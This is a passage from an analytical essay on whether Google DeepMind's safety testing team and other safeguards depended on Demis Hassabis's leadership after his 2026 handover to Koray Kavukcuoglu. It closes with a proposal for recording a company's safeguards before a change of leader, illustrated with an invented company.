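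When Hassabis left, a group of DeepMind's London staff was still seeking union recognition, a possible safeguard that the head of DeepMind could not dissolve. They had begun their campaign in May 2026, hoping to restore some of their influence over military work. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that after the handover, employees worried that American managers would be less inclined to "play nice". Google said it would continue to negotiate in good faith.

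### Other explanations

Google had commercial reasons to reorganise DeepMind whoever was leading it. It unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised to release it the next month, then missed that date and another in mid-July. Three engineers told Nolan that the company had been too slow to make coding a priority. In one week in June, DeepMind lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Jungco's *Google Overhauls AI Leadership as Hassabis Steps Aside, Dean Leaves* cites a Reuters report that some leaders of Google's cloud business welcomed Kavukcuoglu's appointment as good for sales.

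One of Nolan's engineers thought the delays had sped up the changes at the top, because Google's usual response to a failing project is "a huge reorg". If so, pressure from the delays may have produced both the handover and the team's move, without either causing the other. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) notes that Google did not attribute the change of leader to late models. A company would be unlikely to publicise that reason even if it were true, so this is not much evidence either way.

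Google may also have planned the team's move before August. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing a new role for Hassabis, and one engineer told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while. Three weeks is also a short time to plan and announce a move for 90 people. If Google made the plan in the spring and Hassabis accepted it, the decision dates from his tenure and is not evidence about his successor.

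Hassabis withdrew gradually, so the date of the handover is unclear. His biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, said that Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind's research for quite some time and that the announcement only confirmed it, according to *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting by 赵. A source told Axios that Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent releases. Hassabis wrote that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while". Some staff described Hassabis as absent, which Google disputed, saying he was often in the London office and regularly visited California.

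If Kavukcuoglu was already in practical control in November 2025, the Gemini 3 Pro safety report was partly his work, and comparing it with the Argon report would mean comparing two reports produced under the same leader. Their continued publication would then show that he is willing to publish safety reports, but not what would happen under a leader who was unwilling.

Pichai is the other complication, because he was in charge of both men. Moving a team from DeepMind to global affairs, which is not part of DeepMind, probably needed approval from someone with authority over both. Pichai brought responsibility teams into DeepMind in 2024 and was still chief executive when this one left. If he or the executives who advise him changed their minds, that would explain the move even if Kavukcuoglu had no part in it.

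The person who could object did change in August. Hassabis had co-founded DeepMind, won a Nobel Prize and held the title of chief executive, while Kavukcuoglu is one of Google's senior vice presidents. Some employees told Axios that the lower title was a sign of DeepMind's shrinking influence. A team could therefore have depended on Hassabis's standing within Google and lost its place even if his successor shared all his convictions. The four cases omit this possibility because they cover only whether the successor agrees. However, no public evidence shows that Hassabis ever had to defend the team, and Google told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

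Commercial pressure and Hassabis's wish for a different job together adequately explain the handover. It seems more likely that Google's senior management planned the team's move than that Kavukcuoglu decided on it in his first three weeks, though the evidence is thin. The move isn't clearly a lapse, because the team still exists and Google still publishes the kind of test it runs. If the testing counts as a safeguard that has lasted four months under a successor whose views are unknown, the chance that it depended on the leader falls from 50% to about 49%. If the team has lost its early access to new models, that would be at least a partial lapse, and the chance would rise.

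### What to record before a handover

Much of this uncertainty exists because there is no detailed public description of DeepMind's safeguards as they stood on 4 August 2026. A company can avoid this problem with little effort by making a dated list of its safeguards before it changes leaders. For each safeguard, the list should include its budget, its staff's access and the decisions they have recently influenced.

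| What to record | Example for DeepMind's responsibility team | What a later comparison could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Which executive the team reports to, and who can replace its head | Whether it has become easier to overrule |
| Budget | About 90 people, with their spending and share of computing power | A quiet cut after the move |
| Access | Which unreleased models the team can test, and how many days before launch | Whether the staff's fears came true |
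| Recent decisions | The last ten launches, with any test or delay the team asked for and what happened | Whether managers still act on its findings |
| Changes already planned | Any proposal to move the team, with its date and author | Whether the new leader made the decision |

Only the headcount in this table is public. The row on recent decisions would take the most work, but it is the most useful, because managers can stop listening to a team even if it keeps its people and computers. Safety case reviews need their own entry. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it was extending these reviews to large internal deployments of models that have reached its critical levels for AI research. The entry would show how many such reviews there have been and whether any had changed a plan.

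The auditor should also record what is known about the successor's views before seeing what happens to the safeguards. Kavukcuoglu spent 13 years at DeepMind, so colleagues could describe times when he accepted or resisted a delay for safety. Collecting this evidence early keeps the auditor from inferring his stance from the reorganisation and then using that stance to explain the reorganisation.

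Someone other than the old or new leader needs to keep the list, such as an outside auditor or a board committee. The keeper should choose the comparison dates in advance, perhaps six months, one year and three years after the handover, so that neither critics nor defenders can pick a month that suits their case. Leaders often withdraw slowly, as Hassabis apparently did, so the keeper should update the list every quarter and not only when a company announces a departure.

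A comparison with other companies can separate a new leader's effect from the industry's. Suppose the review panel at Larkfield, the invented company in the previous section, had 20 days to review each new model before launch, but 12 a year after a new chief executive arrived. Over the same period, a similar panel at a competitor that kept its chief executive went from 20 days to 15 because the industry had sped up. If Larkfield would otherwise have followed the same trend, the industry accounts for five of the eight lost days and the new leader for three. One competitor is weak evidence for that estimate, so the auditor should use several and leave out any that changed leaders in the same year.
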